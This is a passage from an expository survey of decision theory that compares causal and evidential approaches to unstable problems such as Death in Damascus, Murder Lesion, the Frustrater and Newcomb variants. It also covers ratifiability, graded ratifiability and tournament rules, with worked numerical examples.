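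According to Pacuit's summary, Skyrms argued that it would be incoherent for an agent to act on its first calculation if it sees any chance that further thought will change its decision. He added the proviso that thinking must take little enough effort.

Schwarz, in *Back to ratificationism?*, likes this picture but wonders why evidence that an act looks better should make a person slightly more confident of doing it. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, answers by assuming three things about the agent's psychology: that seeing an act come out above the status quo makes the agent more motivated to do it, that its present motives are a sign of its final ones, and that it tends to do what it is finally motivated to do. These assumptions all seem true of most people most of the time, but they are not part of the U formula.

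### Credences about one's own acts

The model also needs x, and Levi denied that a deliberating agent can have such a credence. His slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. An agent that is still choosing treats all its options as open, and Levi thought it could not do so while forecasting which one it would take.

One of his arguments concerns betting. We can often measure a woman's credence in a claim by the odds at which she would bet on it. But if she bets that she will go to Aleppo, the bet gives her a new reason to go. Her odds then reflect what it would take to get her there, and we learn little from them about how likely she thought the trip was. In another argument, an agent knows its own beliefs and desires and is certain that it will choose rationally. It can work out that it won't take an inferior option, so it gives that option a probability of zero. But then the option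 is no longer open, and the agent has nothing left to decide.

Joyce replied in 2002 that the betting argument shows only that bets are a bad way to measure these credences, which may still exist. He also argued that agents need them, because nobody can settle on going to Aleppo without coming to believe that she will go. This belief helps to make itself true, so it doesn't threaten her freedom in the way someone else's forecast might seem to. In the 2009 talk, he adds that act probabilities are predictions during deliberation, but at equilibrium they measure how strongly the agent's motives pull it toward each act. Since the acts are then tied, the agent still has to pick one.

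I find Joyce's side of this more convincing, since people do predict their own choices while they are making them, if only roughly.

 

Even if Levi were right, the instability would remain. Riding and staying have equal expected utility when the man's credence that the appointment is in Aleppo is 0.45. He might notice that he is drawn to Aleppo and take this as evidence of what Death wrote, without assigning a probability to his own act. But Skyrms's account of how he moves from one credence to the next would no longer apply. Levi's objection is therefore most serious for anyone who requires the agent to reach equilibrium.

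### When the agent may act

On Armendt's view, the man should do whatever has the highest U on the beliefs he has when deliberation ends, whether he gets tired, runs out of time or reaches equilibrium. If it ends when x is 0.2, he should ride to Aleppo. If x is 0.9, he should stay, and at 0.4375 he may do either. Armendt requires him to use all of his current beliefs, but not to acquire better ones.

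Gallow points out an odd consequence of this in a comment on Schwarz's *Decision problems without equilibria*. The man is not permitted to go to Aleppo if he is confident that he will go, or to stay if he is confident that he will stay. With the figures above, riding is permissible only while he thinks it at most 43.75% likely. So a man who always knows what he is about to do could never follow the plain theory in this case.

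Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, avoids this by requiring a rational agent to be in equilibrium. He treats Skyrms's step-by-step process only as a way to see that an equilibrium exists. An ideally rational agent would never have the wrong credences in the first place, so it would not need a process to correct them. If there are several equilibria, the agent is in one with the highest utility.

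On this view, decision theory evaluates the agent's credences about its acts, not the acts themselves. Making a "mixed decision" to ride with probability 0.4375 means ending deliberation with that credence in riding. Arntzenius admits that this is odd, but he prefers it to the usual reading, on which the agent uses a chance device to choose, because people seldom have such a device available. If they did, they would face a different problem with infinitely many more options.

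Joyce agrees about where deliberation should end, but tries to derive it from a duty concerning evidence. He separates evaluating an act from choosing it. An agent must always evaluate its acts by their current U, but it may act on the evaluation only if two further conditions hold:

- its beliefs take in all the evidence that is available and bears on what its acts would cause;
- its evaluation is consistent with confidence that it will do an act with the highest U.

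When x is 0.2, the man's evaluation fails on both counts. He has just learned that he prefers Aleppo, which is readily available evidence about the appointment, and he hasn't used it yet. His preference also depends on his thinking that he probably won't act on it. At equilibrium, learning that the acts are tied gives him no reason to revise his beliefs, and he can be certain that he will choose an act with the highest U because both acts have it.

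### Murder Lesion

In 2007 Andy Egan published several cases that he took to be counterexamples to causal decision theory. In one, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Killing him would be very good for her, while missing would be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts. Mary is well trained and expects she would hit. However, a brain lesion tends to cause both murder attempts and a shaking hand at the critical moment, and most people who shoot have it.

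Joyce puts figures on the case. A hit is worth 10, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. Thirty percent of people have the lesion, and 70% of them shoot, always missing. Of the people without it, 10% shoot, and they always hit. If Mary's credence that she has the lesion is 0.3, then:

U(shoot) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4

U(refrain) = 0

The lesion is much more common among people who shoot. They make up 28% of the population (21% with the lesion and 7% without it), so the probability of the lesion given shooting is 0.75, and V(shoot) is −5. Egan concluded that causal decision theory endorses shooting and that shooting is plainly irrational. He held that it is irrational to choose an option "that you confidently expect will cause the worse outcome".

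Armendt thinks Egan has conflated two moments in Mary's deliberation. The theory recommends shooting on her initial beliefs, when she thinks she probably lacks the lesion. Once she confidently expects to miss, her beliefs have changed, and the U formula favors refraining. Egan described the theory as holding fixed the agent's initial views about how the world works, but it uses the agent's *current* views. Armendt also suspects that the intuition against shooting comes from stopping after one step of deliberation. If Mary took another, she would see that refraining is a sign that she lacks the lesion, which makes shooting look good again.

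Egan's principle also rules out refraining. On Joyce's figures, the probability of the lesion given refraining is 0.125, so if Mary decides to refrain, she should be 87.5% confident that shooting would have turned out better. If she decides to shoot, she should be only 75% confident that refraining would have turned out better. So the principle can't explain why refraining is the uniquely rational choice. Joyce suggests that framing and loss aversion may explain the intuition, but Armendt doubts it, since Egan's description emphasizes what Mary expects rather than how much she dreads it.

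Joyce argues that Mary's evaluation of 4 for shooting is correct at the outset, but that she isn't yet entitled to act on it. In equilibrium, her credence that she has the lesion is one half, both acts have a U of zero, and she may pick either. Joyce therefore denies both that causal decision theory tells her to shoot and that only refraining is rational.

To say how likely Mary then is to shoot, Joyce has to decide what she holds fixed as she deliberates. If she holds fixed what each act indicates about the lesion, her credence that she will shoot ends at 0.6. If she instead holds fixed how often people with and without the lesion shoot, it ends at 0.4 and can never rise above 0.7. Joyce thinks the second method fits the case better because it treats Mary's choice as partly an effect of the lesion, but he has no principled argument against the first. The equilibrium requirement therefore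 introduces an assumption about how agents see their own freedom, although here the assumption doesn't affect which acts are permissible.

Philosophers still disagree about the case. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, finds Egan's counterexamples compelling and develops a new theory in response, staying as close to causal decision theory as he can. Arif Ahmed argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if causal decision theory is right about Newcomb's problem, it is right about Egan's cases too. Anyone who takes two boxes but thinks Mary must refrain needs to find a relevant difference between Newcomb's problem and Mary's case.

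### Foreseen regret

Arntzenius thinks he has found one in regret. His maxim, taken from Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien", is that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her decisions. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem satisfies it, because becoming certain that she will take both boxes does not make her wish to take only one.

In a different case from Egan, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like them dead, but not if he is one himself. Pressing is worth 10 if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. His credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but 0.9 given that he presses and 0 given that he doesn't. At first, pressing has a U of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Once he is sure that he will press, its U is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89, and he wishes he had decided otherwise. If he decides not to press,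 he becomes certain that he isn't a psychopath, and regrets that decision too.

Arntzenius supports the maxim with a principle about advice. An agent should follow the advice of a friend who shares its values and starting beliefs but knows more, and should trust its own better-informed future self in the same way. So its present U for an act should equal the average U it expects to assign later. But Johnny's beliefs already satisfy this principle. His credences give him a 1 in 90 chance of pushing, so the average is (1/90) × (−89) + (89/90) × 10, which is 8.9 again, and his future selves do not, on average, disagree with him. He expects regret only when he supposes that he makes a particular choice, and the argument about the friend doesn't show that this is irrational.

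In equilibrium, pushing and not pushing both have a U of zero. With Arntzenius's utilities, this happens when Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11 and his credence that he will push is 10/99. (The paper gives 9/110 and 10/110, at which pushing would still have a U of 1.) Johnny does not regret being in this state, but he will still either push or not push, and as soon as he sees which, he will wish for the other. The man in Damascus has the same problem. If he picks Aleppo from equilibrium and becomes sure of it, the U of going to Aleppo drops from 45 to 0 and the U of staying in Damascus rises to 90. Arntzenius avoids regret only by treating the credences, rather than the act, as the decision.

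Armendt and Joyce both worry less about foreseen regret. In these cases the agent can foresee regretting any pure act, so a rule that prohibited every regrettable act would prohibit everything the agent can do. Joyce also considers a weaker rule, which prohibits a regrettable act only if some alternative would not be regretted. That rule has no effect when every act is regrettable. The argument from regret therefore gives the equilibrium requirement little support, and its support must come mostly from Joyce's argument from evidence.

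### When deliberation has a cost

Joyce's duty applies to freely available information, but deliberation takes time that the agent could spend on something else. Armendt argues that an agent who stops early for this reason and chooses the act with the highest U can be perfectly rational. Joyce would accept this when the agent would lose enough by continuing, so on this point the two differ mainly over ideal agents who lose nothing by deliberating.

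Even if the man loses nothing by deliberating further, it isn't obvious that doing so has a higher U than acting now. Armendt says an agent should seek more information when the expected utility of doing so is at least as high as that of acting now. Suppose the man's x is 0.2. Riding at once has a U of 64. Given his present beliefs, deliberating further and then choosing with the equilibrium odds has a U of at most 0.4375 × 64 + 0.5625 × 26, or about 42.6. (It is lower still if Death's forecast tracks how the man breaks the tie.) His present beliefs therefore imply that he should stop deliberating and ride. Joyce can answer that those beliefs are defective because they leave out evidence he already has. This is reasonable, but it relies on a standard for beliefs that the man could not get from the U formula alone.

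The equilibrium can also be hard to find. In a lopsided problem with many acts, few people could work out exactly which credences leave the surviving acts tied. Armendt suggests skipping the calculation. Someone who recognizes an unstable problem knows that deliberation ends in a tie, and the way to deal with a tie is to "just pick". All three theorists can accept this as a rule of thumb, although with many acts the agent may first have to exclude some that would not survive to equilibrium. Their practical advice about Damascus is nearly the same, but they disagree about whether someone who acts before reaching the tie has made a mistake.

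### Problems with no stable state

Schwarz argues that deliberation should sometimes end in indecision. Suppose a nearly perfect predictor has filled a black box and a white box, and the agent may open one. If she predicted black, she put $1 million in the white box and $2 in the black. If she predicted white, she put $1,000 in the black box and $1 in the white. An evidential decision theorist opens the black box, although he is almost certain that the million is in the white one. Schwarz thinks this is as irrational as one-boxing. Opening the white box would also be irrational, because the agent would then expect more in the black one. Schwarz concludes that a rational agent should remain undecided.

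He later found a difficulty with this. In Skyrms's model, a state of indecision is worth the average U of the acts, so the man in Damascus values his equilibrium at 45. But suppose Death can also foresee, with the same 90% reliability, how the man's indecision will resolve. The man then has a 10% chance of surviving, so the state is worth 0.1 × 100 − 0.4375 × 10, or about 5.6. Going straight to either city has a U of 45, so he would rather choose than stay undecided. But as soon as he chooses one city, the other looks better, so no state is stable when indecision is valued this way.

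In a sharper version, Death correctly predicts straight choices only 60% of the time but is never wrong about how indecision resolves. The man therefore has a 40% chance of surviving if he simply chooses a city and no chance if he stays undecided. Whichever city he chooses, he will think that the other would have given him a 60% chance, which is a difficulty for the tempting view that he should choose a city and that it doesn't matter which.

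In the original problem, the man would benefit from choosing a city by tossing a coin whose result Death could not foresee. He would then have an even chance of survival, whichever city Death's book lists, and an average payoff of 45 after the cost of travel. But Armendt warns that adding an option changes the problem instead of solving it, and one can always stipulate that Death punishes people who toss coins.

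Arntzenius might reply that indecision is only a set of credences and does not include a process of resolving it that Death could foresee. Schwarz answers with Death's sister, who kills anyone who ends up unsure what he will do. A man facing her would surely do better to just pick a city than to deliberate until he is unsure. Arntzenius does rule out predictors whose behavior changes abruptly with the agent's credences, because he thinks the laws of physics are probably continuous. But that wouldn't exclude a sister who becomes steadily more likely to kill the man as he becomes less sure.

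In his comment, Gallow attributes the problem to treating indecision as something the agent can choose. If indecision is a third option that brings certain death, Brouwer's theorem still guarantees an equilibrium, which in the symmetrical case gives the third option zero probability and each city one half. But an agent with these probabilities is undecided between the cities, so the theory would both require and prohibit indecision. Schwarz agrees that indecision is not a further option, but he maintains that it can still be the solution to a decision problem, and that a theory which allows this has to take the bad consequences of indecision into account.

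Schwarz is unsure what to say about problems without an equilibrium. Perhaps every choice in them is irrational, or decision theory gives no verdict, or which choices are permitted is indeterminate, or the agent needs a backup rule. Armendt does not need to decide among these, because the unadorned theory does not require an equilibrium. The man still has a credence about where his appointment is, and when he has to leave, he can go to whichever city has the higher U at that moment.

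## Whether a further rule of choice is needed

On Armendt's view, what the man in Damascus should do depends on how likely he thinks he is to ride to Aleppo. Many decision theorists want a rule that recommends the same act whatever he expects to do. Most of the rules they have proposed are based on how good an act would look to someone who had just chosen it.

### Ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey proposed such a rule in 1983. Newcomb's problem had convinced him that the act with the highest V is not always the right one, and he hoped to repair evidential decision theory without building causation into it. Under his rule, the agent should choose a *ratifiable* act, one that would still look best once the agent had decided on it.

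Jeffrey supposed that the agent has made its final decision but might slip and do something else. If it has decided on one box, the probability that the million is there is 0.99, and a slip would not be further evidence about the forecast. Taking both boxes by accident would then have a V of $991,000, against $990,000 for carrying out the decision, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If the agent has decided on both boxes, V is $11,000 for taking both and $10,000 for taking one, so two-boxing is ratifiable.

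This works only if one agent's slip in carrying out a decision is no evidence of what the other agent does. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, mentions a difficulty that Bas van Fraassen raised about a prisoner's dilemma between clones, who might be so alike that they even slip alike. If one clone decides to leave the thousand but takes it by accident, that is evidence that the other has taken it too. Leaving the thousand is then ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, although Jeffrey wanted to exclude it.

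William Harper and Paul Weirich gave versions that suppose the *act* is done, not just decided on, and compare the alternatives by U. Write U(B given A) for the U that B would have if the agent learned that it was doing A:

U(B given A) = Σ P(K given A) × v(B & K)

An act A is ratifiable if U(A given A) is at least as high as U(B given A) for every available act B. U(A given A) equals V(A), but U(B given A) for the other acts can't be calculated from V. To calculate it, the agent has to separate what it can influence from what it can't. Skyrms concludes that evidential decision theory still needs causal distinctions if it uses ratifiability, and that anyone who has made those distinctions can more simply use U.

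In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is the only ratifiable act. It also has the highest U on any beliefs, so the rule adds nothing. In other problems the only ratifiable act looks like a poor choice. Gallow describes a shell game that Skyrms devised, in which a perfect predictor has put money under three shells:

| | Forecast: F | Forecast: G | Forecast: H |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take shell F | $1 | $1 | $1 |
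| Take shell G | $0 | $9 | $10 |
| Take shell H | $0 | $10 | $9 |

Someone who takes F knows that the other shells are empty, so F is ratifiable. Someone who takes G or H knows that the other of those two holds a dollar more, so neither is ratifiable. A strict rule of ratifiability therefore makes the agent take F for $1, when either of the other shells would certainly have given it $9.

### Several ratifiable acts, or none

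Skyrms's Nice Demon rewards an agent for doing what it predicted. If the demon predicted the agent's act, the agent receives 1 for act 1 or 2 for act 2. Otherwise the agent receives nothing. The demon is never wrong. Both acts are ratifiable, so the agent needs some other way to choose between them. If x is the agent's credence that it will do act 1, then U is x for act 1 and 2 × (1 − x) for act 2, so act 1 has the higher U whenever x is above two thirds.

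Harper would have the agent pick the ratifiable act that has the highest U at the last moment of deliberation. Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that this rule could still recommend act 1 when act 2 is plainly the rational choice. He thinks beliefs held just before a decision are already out of date, because they leave out what the agent will learn from making the decision.

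The Nice Demon also suggests that deliberation will not always bring V and U into agreement. While the agent is undecided, V is 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. If the agent settles on act 1, it becomes certain that the demon foresaw this, and U is then 1 for act 1 and 0 for act 2. Skyrms proved that if the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, no coherent model of deliberation can remove such disagreements for every set of starting beliefs. He allowed that a defender might reply by excluding agents who start with beliefs like those in the Nice Demon.

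In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. If ratifiability is a strict requirement, whatever the man does is irrational. Harper let the agent randomize, which usually creates a ratifiable option, and regarded cases without randomization as pathological. Weirich thinks a rule of choice should cover these cases too, and argues that an unratifiable act can be rational. He thinks it is futile to reject staying in favor of riding when the same reasoning leads back to staying.

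Weirich turned this into a rule. An act is *opposed* if, on the supposition that the agent does it, some alternative has a higher U, and no chain of steps leads from that alternative back to the original act. Each step must go to an act whose U is at least as high as the previous act's, on the supposition that the agent does the previous act. The agent should discard the opposed acts and choose the remaining act with the highest V. If the number of acts is finite, at least one always remains, because an agent that keeps moving from an opposed act to one that opposes it can never return to an act it has left, and so must eventually reach an unopposed act.

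In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing opposes one-boxing and not vice versa, so the rule recommends two-boxing. In Damascus, neither act is opposed, and V is 10 for staying and 0 for riding, so the man should stay. In the shell game, the agent should take G or H. These verdicts are attractive, but the rule reintroduces V to choose among the remaining acts.

Skyrms treated ratifiability as a consequence of self-knowledge. Suppose an agent is about to get some information, and knows that it will then choose an act with the highest U and how it will break any ties. Skyrms proved that this agent is already certain that it will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem, for example, it is certain from the start that it will take both boxes. But nobody could have all this self-knowledge when facing a Mean Demon, which punishes people for doing what it predicted, with a loss of 50 for act 1 and 100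 for act 2, because neither act is ratifiable. If we drop the assumption that the agent knows how it will break ties, the only consistent credences are two thirds for act 1 and one third for act 2, where the acts are tied. Skyrms suggested that an agent who sees that no act is ratifiable may as well choose whichever currently has the highest U and accept the regret.

### Comparing regrets

David James Barnett and Gallow compare the *size* of the regrets. For a choice between A and B, their rule, known as graded ratifiability, takes two numbers:

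score of A = U(A given A) − U(B given A)

score of B = U(B given B) − U(A given B)

The agent should do the act with the higher score. A negative score measures how much the agent would expect to have lost by choosing that act instead of the other. With the figures from the last section, the man's scores are:

| | U of riding to Aleppo | U of staying in Damascus | Score of the act supposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
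| Supposing he rides | 0 | 90 | −90 |
| Supposing he stays | 80 | 10 | −70 |

He would regret either choice, but would regret staying less, so he should stay. His credence that he will ride, x, does not appear in either score, so the advice is the same whatever he expects to do. Gallow thinks this is right, because the man can already work out that deciding on Aleppo would be evidence that Death is there. If he takes this into account only after deciding, he is treating predictable evidence as a surprise.

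Evidential decision theory also takes this evidence into account, but Gallow thinks it uses the wrong part. An act can be evidence both of how good the world already is and of how much better or worse the act makes things than the alternative would. Gallow counts only the second. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing scores $1,000 and one-boxing scores −$1,000, however accurate the forecast is.

Podgorski, in *Tournament Decision Theory*, gives a case that brings out the difference. A nearly perfect predictor offers a choice between two boxes. If it expected the agent to take box A, it put $10,000 in A and nothing in B. If it expected the agent to take box B, it paid $1 million into the agent's bank account yesterday, and put $1,000 in B and nothing in A. Taking B has by far the higher V, but nearly all of that is money the agent already has. On the graded rule, A scores $10,000 and B scores $1,000,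 so the agent should take A. (Both acts are ratifiable, so Weirich's rule would choose B, for the sake of the news about the bank account.)

The graded rule doesn't always match the intuitions that motivated it. In Egan's case of the button that kills all psychopaths, pressing scores −89 and not pressing scores −10, so under the rule Johnny should not press, as most people think. But on Joyce's figures for Murder Lesion, shooting scores −5 and refraining scores −7.5, so under the rule Mary should shoot, the verdict Egan objected to.

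Graded ratifiability can also prohibit an act that the agent knows to be its best. *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (Spencer 2023) objects to it on this ground. In Podgorski's boxes, an agent that is sure it will take B, and sure that the predictor foresaw this, knows that B holds $1,000 and A holds nothing. Calling the agent irrational for taking B would be strange. Gallow could answer that the agent was free to decide on A and would then have known that A was better by $10,000. But this answer requires the further claim that an agent should discount what it knows about its own choice.

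With three or more acts, the comparisons can form a cycle. Gallow describes three boxes, P, Q and R, and an 80% reliable predictor. The predictor put $150 in P if it expected the agent to take Q, $100 in Q if it expected R, and $50 in R if it expected P. Compared in pairs, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. Barnett accepts the cycle as the agent's preferences. Gallow thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, so he borrows a method from voting theory. The agent lists its comparisons from the widest margin to the narrowest and strikes out any that would complete a cycle with those above it. Here the agent strikes out the preference for R over P, so it takes P.

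He also points out that duplicate options do not affect his rule. Suppose a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever city she predicted the agent would choose. Her forecast is right 90% of the time for people who go to Damascus and 60% of the time for people who go to Aleppo. Under the U formula, an agent who starts out thinking it is equally likely to choose either city should go to Damascus. But if there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and the agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to take any of the six routes, it should go to Aleppo. It is odd that the number of roads matters. However, the U formula does not require an agent to start by treating its options as equally likely, so a defender of the unadorned theory can blame that assumption for the result.

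### The Frustrater

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells published a harder case for causal decision theory in 2019. The agent may take box A, box B or an envelope. The envelope holds $40, and the two boxes together hold $100. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, has divided this money so as to thwart the agent:

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take box A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
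| Take box B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, shows that the envelope can never have the highest U. The amounts in the two boxes add up to $100 in each column, so U(A) + U(B) = $100 whatever credences the agent has in the three forecasts. At least one box must therefore have a U of $50 or more, while the U of the envelope is always $40. Requiring the agent to reach equilibrium doesn't change this. At the symmetrical equilibrium, the agent gives half its credence to each box and none to the envelope, and each box has a U of $50.

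Many people nevertheless judge that the agent should take the envelope. If the Frustrater is nearly always right, people who take a box go home with almost nothing and people who take the envelope go home with $40. Two-boxers also end up poorer than one-boxers, but a two-boxer can reply that she left with $1,000 more than she would have had by taking one box. Someone who takes box A has no such defence, because she expects that box B holds $100 and that even the envelope would have been $40 better. The agent who takes the envelope expects to have missed only $10. On the graded rule, the envelope therefore beats each box by 30.

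Arif Ahmed's Dicing with Death, from 2014, has the same structure. The agent may go to Aleppo, go to Damascus, or pay a small fee to let a coin decide, and Death cannot foresee how the coin will land. The cities correspond to the boxes and the coin to the envelope. In Podgorski's version, surviving is worth 1,000 and the coin costs 1. If death is worth 0, the U's of the two cities add up to 1,000, so one of them is at least 500, while the coin has a U of 499. The coin therefore never has the highest U. But an agent that tosses the coin has an even chance of surviving, whereas an agent that picks a city will almost certainly die. Ahmed compares the case to a high-stakes game of hide-and-seek, in which it is better to face an opponent who can't predict where you will hide.

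Spencer wanted an argument that did not rely on intuitions about the case. He proposes that a rational agent always prefers a decision with an option sure to yield $40 to one in which every option yields less, because having more options is never a disadvantage to someone who will choose well. Suppose an agent can enter either a room where it receives $35 or a room where it faces the Frustrater. An agent that knows it will follow U knows it will take a box, probably an empty one, so it prefers the $35. Spencer thinks this preference is reasonable for such an agent, but he objects that a perfectly rational agent would not need to protect itself from its own future choice.

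A causal decision theorist can reject the intuition, and Spencer counts Joyce among those who remain unconvinced. If the friend from the first section could see inside the boxes, she would never advise taking the envelope, because at least one box holds more than $40 whatever the forecast was. An agent that takes the envelope and trusts the Frustrater also knowingly accepts $10 less than it could have had from either box. On this view, people who follow U end up with less money because of the Frustrater, as two-boxers do because of Newcomb's predictor, and in neither case does this show that they have chosen badly. The difficulty is that, unlike in Newcomb's problem, the friend's advice changes with the forecast, so the agent cannot tell in advance which box she would recommend.

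Solomon replies by allowing for risk aversion. When the agent's credence is evenly split, a box is a gamble between $100 and nothing, and a cautious person may sensibly prefer a certain $40. For instance, some theories of risk let an agent weight a one-half chance of a prize as if it were one quarter, which would make each box worth $25. But risk aversion can't be the whole explanation, because it gives no reason to prefer the coin in Dicing with Death. If the agent thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, the coin offers an even chance of 999 or −1 and each city offers an even chance of 1,000 or 0, so the coin is as risky as a city.

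Rhys Borchert has appealed to evidence too unspecific to support any exact credence. Suppose the agent can say only that the probability of each box holding the $100 is between 0.1 and 0.9. If it judges each act by its lowest U across that range, each box is worth $10 and the envelope $40. The same reasoning favours the coin over the cities, because the agent knows that its chance of surviving with the coin is exactly one half. This approach explains more than risk aversion does, but it needs both imprecise credences and a cautious rule for using them. It also gives no reason to take the envelope when the agent's evidence supports an exact credence, for example because the agent can see that it has no inclination toward either box.

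### Giving up dominance

Spencer and Wells also used a frustrating predictor to argue against dominance reasoning. In their example, as Gallow presents it, the agent points to a black box or a white box and receives its contents. The predictor put $100 in the box it thought the agent would *not* point to. Its predictions are always correct for people who point with their left hand, but correct only half the time for people who point with their right. Pointing with the right hand costs a small fee, say $1.

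| | The $100 is in the white box | The $100 is in the black box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Point to black, left hand | $0 | $100 |
| Point to white, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Point to black, right hand | −$1 | $99 |
| Point to white, right hand | $99 | −$1 |

Pointing to either box with the left hand leaves the agent $1 better off than pointing to the same box with the right, wherever the money is, so right-handed pointing is dominated. But an agent who points with the right hand has an even chance of $99, while one who points with the left is certain to get an empty box. Spencer and Wells concluded that it can be rational to choose a dominated act.

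Gallow cautiously agrees. On his rule, pointing to black with the left hand beats pointing to black with the right by only 2. But pointing to white with the right hand beats pointing to black with the left by 98. The comparisons form a cycle, and the stronger ones favour the right hand. He argues that dominance normally rules out an act because choosing it means passing up a better one, but here that is true of every act, so it can't count decisively against any of them.

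Accepting this weakens the case for two-boxing, which the first section defended by dominance. Gallow can still distinguish the two problems. Two-boxing is the better act even supposing that the agent two-boxes, whereas an agent that points to black with its left hand must conclude that pointing to white would have been $100 better. But this distinction replaces a simple principle about states of the world with one about what an agent would think after choosing. Evidential decision theorists will ask why the agent's other thoughts, such as that it will leave with only $1,000, should not matter too.

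### Combining the envelope with two-boxing

Theorists who like the graded rule generally want to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and the envelope in the Frustrater. Borchert and Spencer, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, argue that these choices are hard to combine. They merge the two problems into one in which the agent may take box A, box B or the envelope, or pay $20 for the envelope. The boxes now share $200, divided as in the Frustrater, and a second predictor has added $40 to the envelope and to each box if it expected the agent to pay.

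| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: envelope | Forecast: pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take box A | $0 | $200 | $100 | $140 |
| Take box B | $200 | $0 | $100 | $140 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Pay for the envelope | $20 | $20 | $20 | $60 |

Paying for something the agent could have for free is like one-boxing, since paying only gives the agent good news about the forecast. Taking a box here repeats the mistake of taking one in the Frustrater. So someone who two-boxes in Newcomb's problem and takes the envelope in the Frustrater should, it seems, take the envelope here without paying.

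No weighted average of V and U ranks taking the envelope first. If the predictors are perfect, V is $60 for paying, $40 for taking the envelope and $0 for either box. U is always $20 higher for taking the envelope than for paying, and at least $60 higher for the better box than for the envelope. If V has more than half the weight, paying beats taking the envelope. If V has half the weight or less, the better box beats the envelope by at least $10.

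Gallow's rule also fails to recommend the envelope. An agent that takes a box expects that the envelope would have been $40 better, but an agent that takes the envelope now expects that each box would have been $60 better, so the rule favors the boxes by $20. The same thing happens if the boxes in the ordinary Frustrater share $200 instead of $100. Borchert and Spencer think this is a mistake, because the extra money doesn't make the boxes less frustrating. An agent that takes one will still almost certainly find it empty.

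They are just as critical of a theory that Spencer had proposed earlier. An agent using it starts with U and looks for an act that has the highest U and would still have the highest U on the supposition that the agent chooses it. If there is no such act, the agent holds fewer facts about the past fixed and tries again, using V only if every attempt fails. In the merged problem, any facts that settle what is in the envelope also settle enough about the boxes to make the choice unstable, so the agent falls back on V and pays the $20.

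The merged problem is difficult only for people who accept both original verdicts. An evidential decision theorist can pay, and a causal decision theorist can take a box. A defender of Gallow might also say that the size of the prize should matter, since an agent that takes the envelope gives up more when the boxes hold more. But that would not easily explain why so many people's confidence in the envelope depends on how the boxes are filled rather than on how much they hold.

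### Tournaments

Podgorski accepts the graded comparison for two acts and asks how to extend it to more. An obvious method is to give each act an overall score. Wedgwood's theory does this by measuring an act against a benchmark, which in Podgorski's presentation is the average U of all the available acts on the supposition that the agent does that one. Suppose that Death is a nearly perfect predictor and the agent can also go to Babylon, where it will certainly be killed:

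| | Death expects Aleppo | Death expects Damascus | Death expects Babylon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | −1 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| Go to Babylon | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Babylon is never better than the other cities and is usually far worse. But Aleppo falls about 266 short of its benchmark and Damascus about 366 short, while Babylon meets its benchmark exactly, because every city is equally bad if Death expects the agent in Babylon. The agent would therefore have to go to Babylon. Wedgwood avoids this by excluding dominated acts before he calculates the benchmarks. Podgorski replies, following Rachael Briggs, that if death in Babylon were slightly less unpleasant, Babylon would no longer be dominated, and the agent would again have to go there.

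He then proves that no system of scores can avoid this kind of trouble. Suppose the ranking of two acts must not depend on which other acts are available. Take any acts A and B, and add a third act C that is exactly as good as A, whether we suppose that the agent does A or that it does C. A and C must then have the same overall score, so they must rank the same way against B. But we can choose C so that its comparison with B differs from A's in every other respect. The ranking of A and B can therefore depend only on U(A given A) and U(B given B), which are V(A) and V(B). Anyone who wants to score acts this way and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem has to let other options affect the ranking.

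Podgorski drops overall scores and compares every pair of acts, as in a round-robin tournament, with the graded comparison deciding each match. The permissible acts are the smallest group whose members all beat every act outside it. He doesn't insist on this rule, but the main alternatives only narrow the group further. Babylon loses both its matches and Aleppo beats Damascus, so the agent should stay in Aleppo. In Dicing with Death, the coin beats both cities. An impermissible act can never affect which other acts are permissible.

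Permissible options still can, as Podgorski shows with an example from Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden. A perfect predictor has filled three crates:

| | Forecast: A | Forecast: B | Forecast: C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take crate A | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Take crate B | $1,001 | $0 | $0 |
| Take crate C | $0 | $1 | $0 |

B is never worse than A and is sometimes better, so if these were the only options, the agent would have to take B. But C beats B, and A beats C, so with all three available every crate is permissible. Podgorski admits it is a drawback that adding C makes A permissible, but he finds this tolerable in such a puzzling case. Part of the problem is that a tournament counts only wins, so A's win over C by 1,000 counts the same as C's win over B by 1. Gallow's method takes the margins into account, so it would never let the agent take C.

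The tournament uses the same comparisons between pairs as Gallow's method, so it also gives the same answers when a frustrating predictor has more money to give away. The envelope beats both boxes when they hold $100 between them and loses to both when they hold $200. In the merged problem, the agent should take a box under both methods. A causal decision theorist who uses only the U formula takes a box in all three problems.

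## What to assume about the other agent

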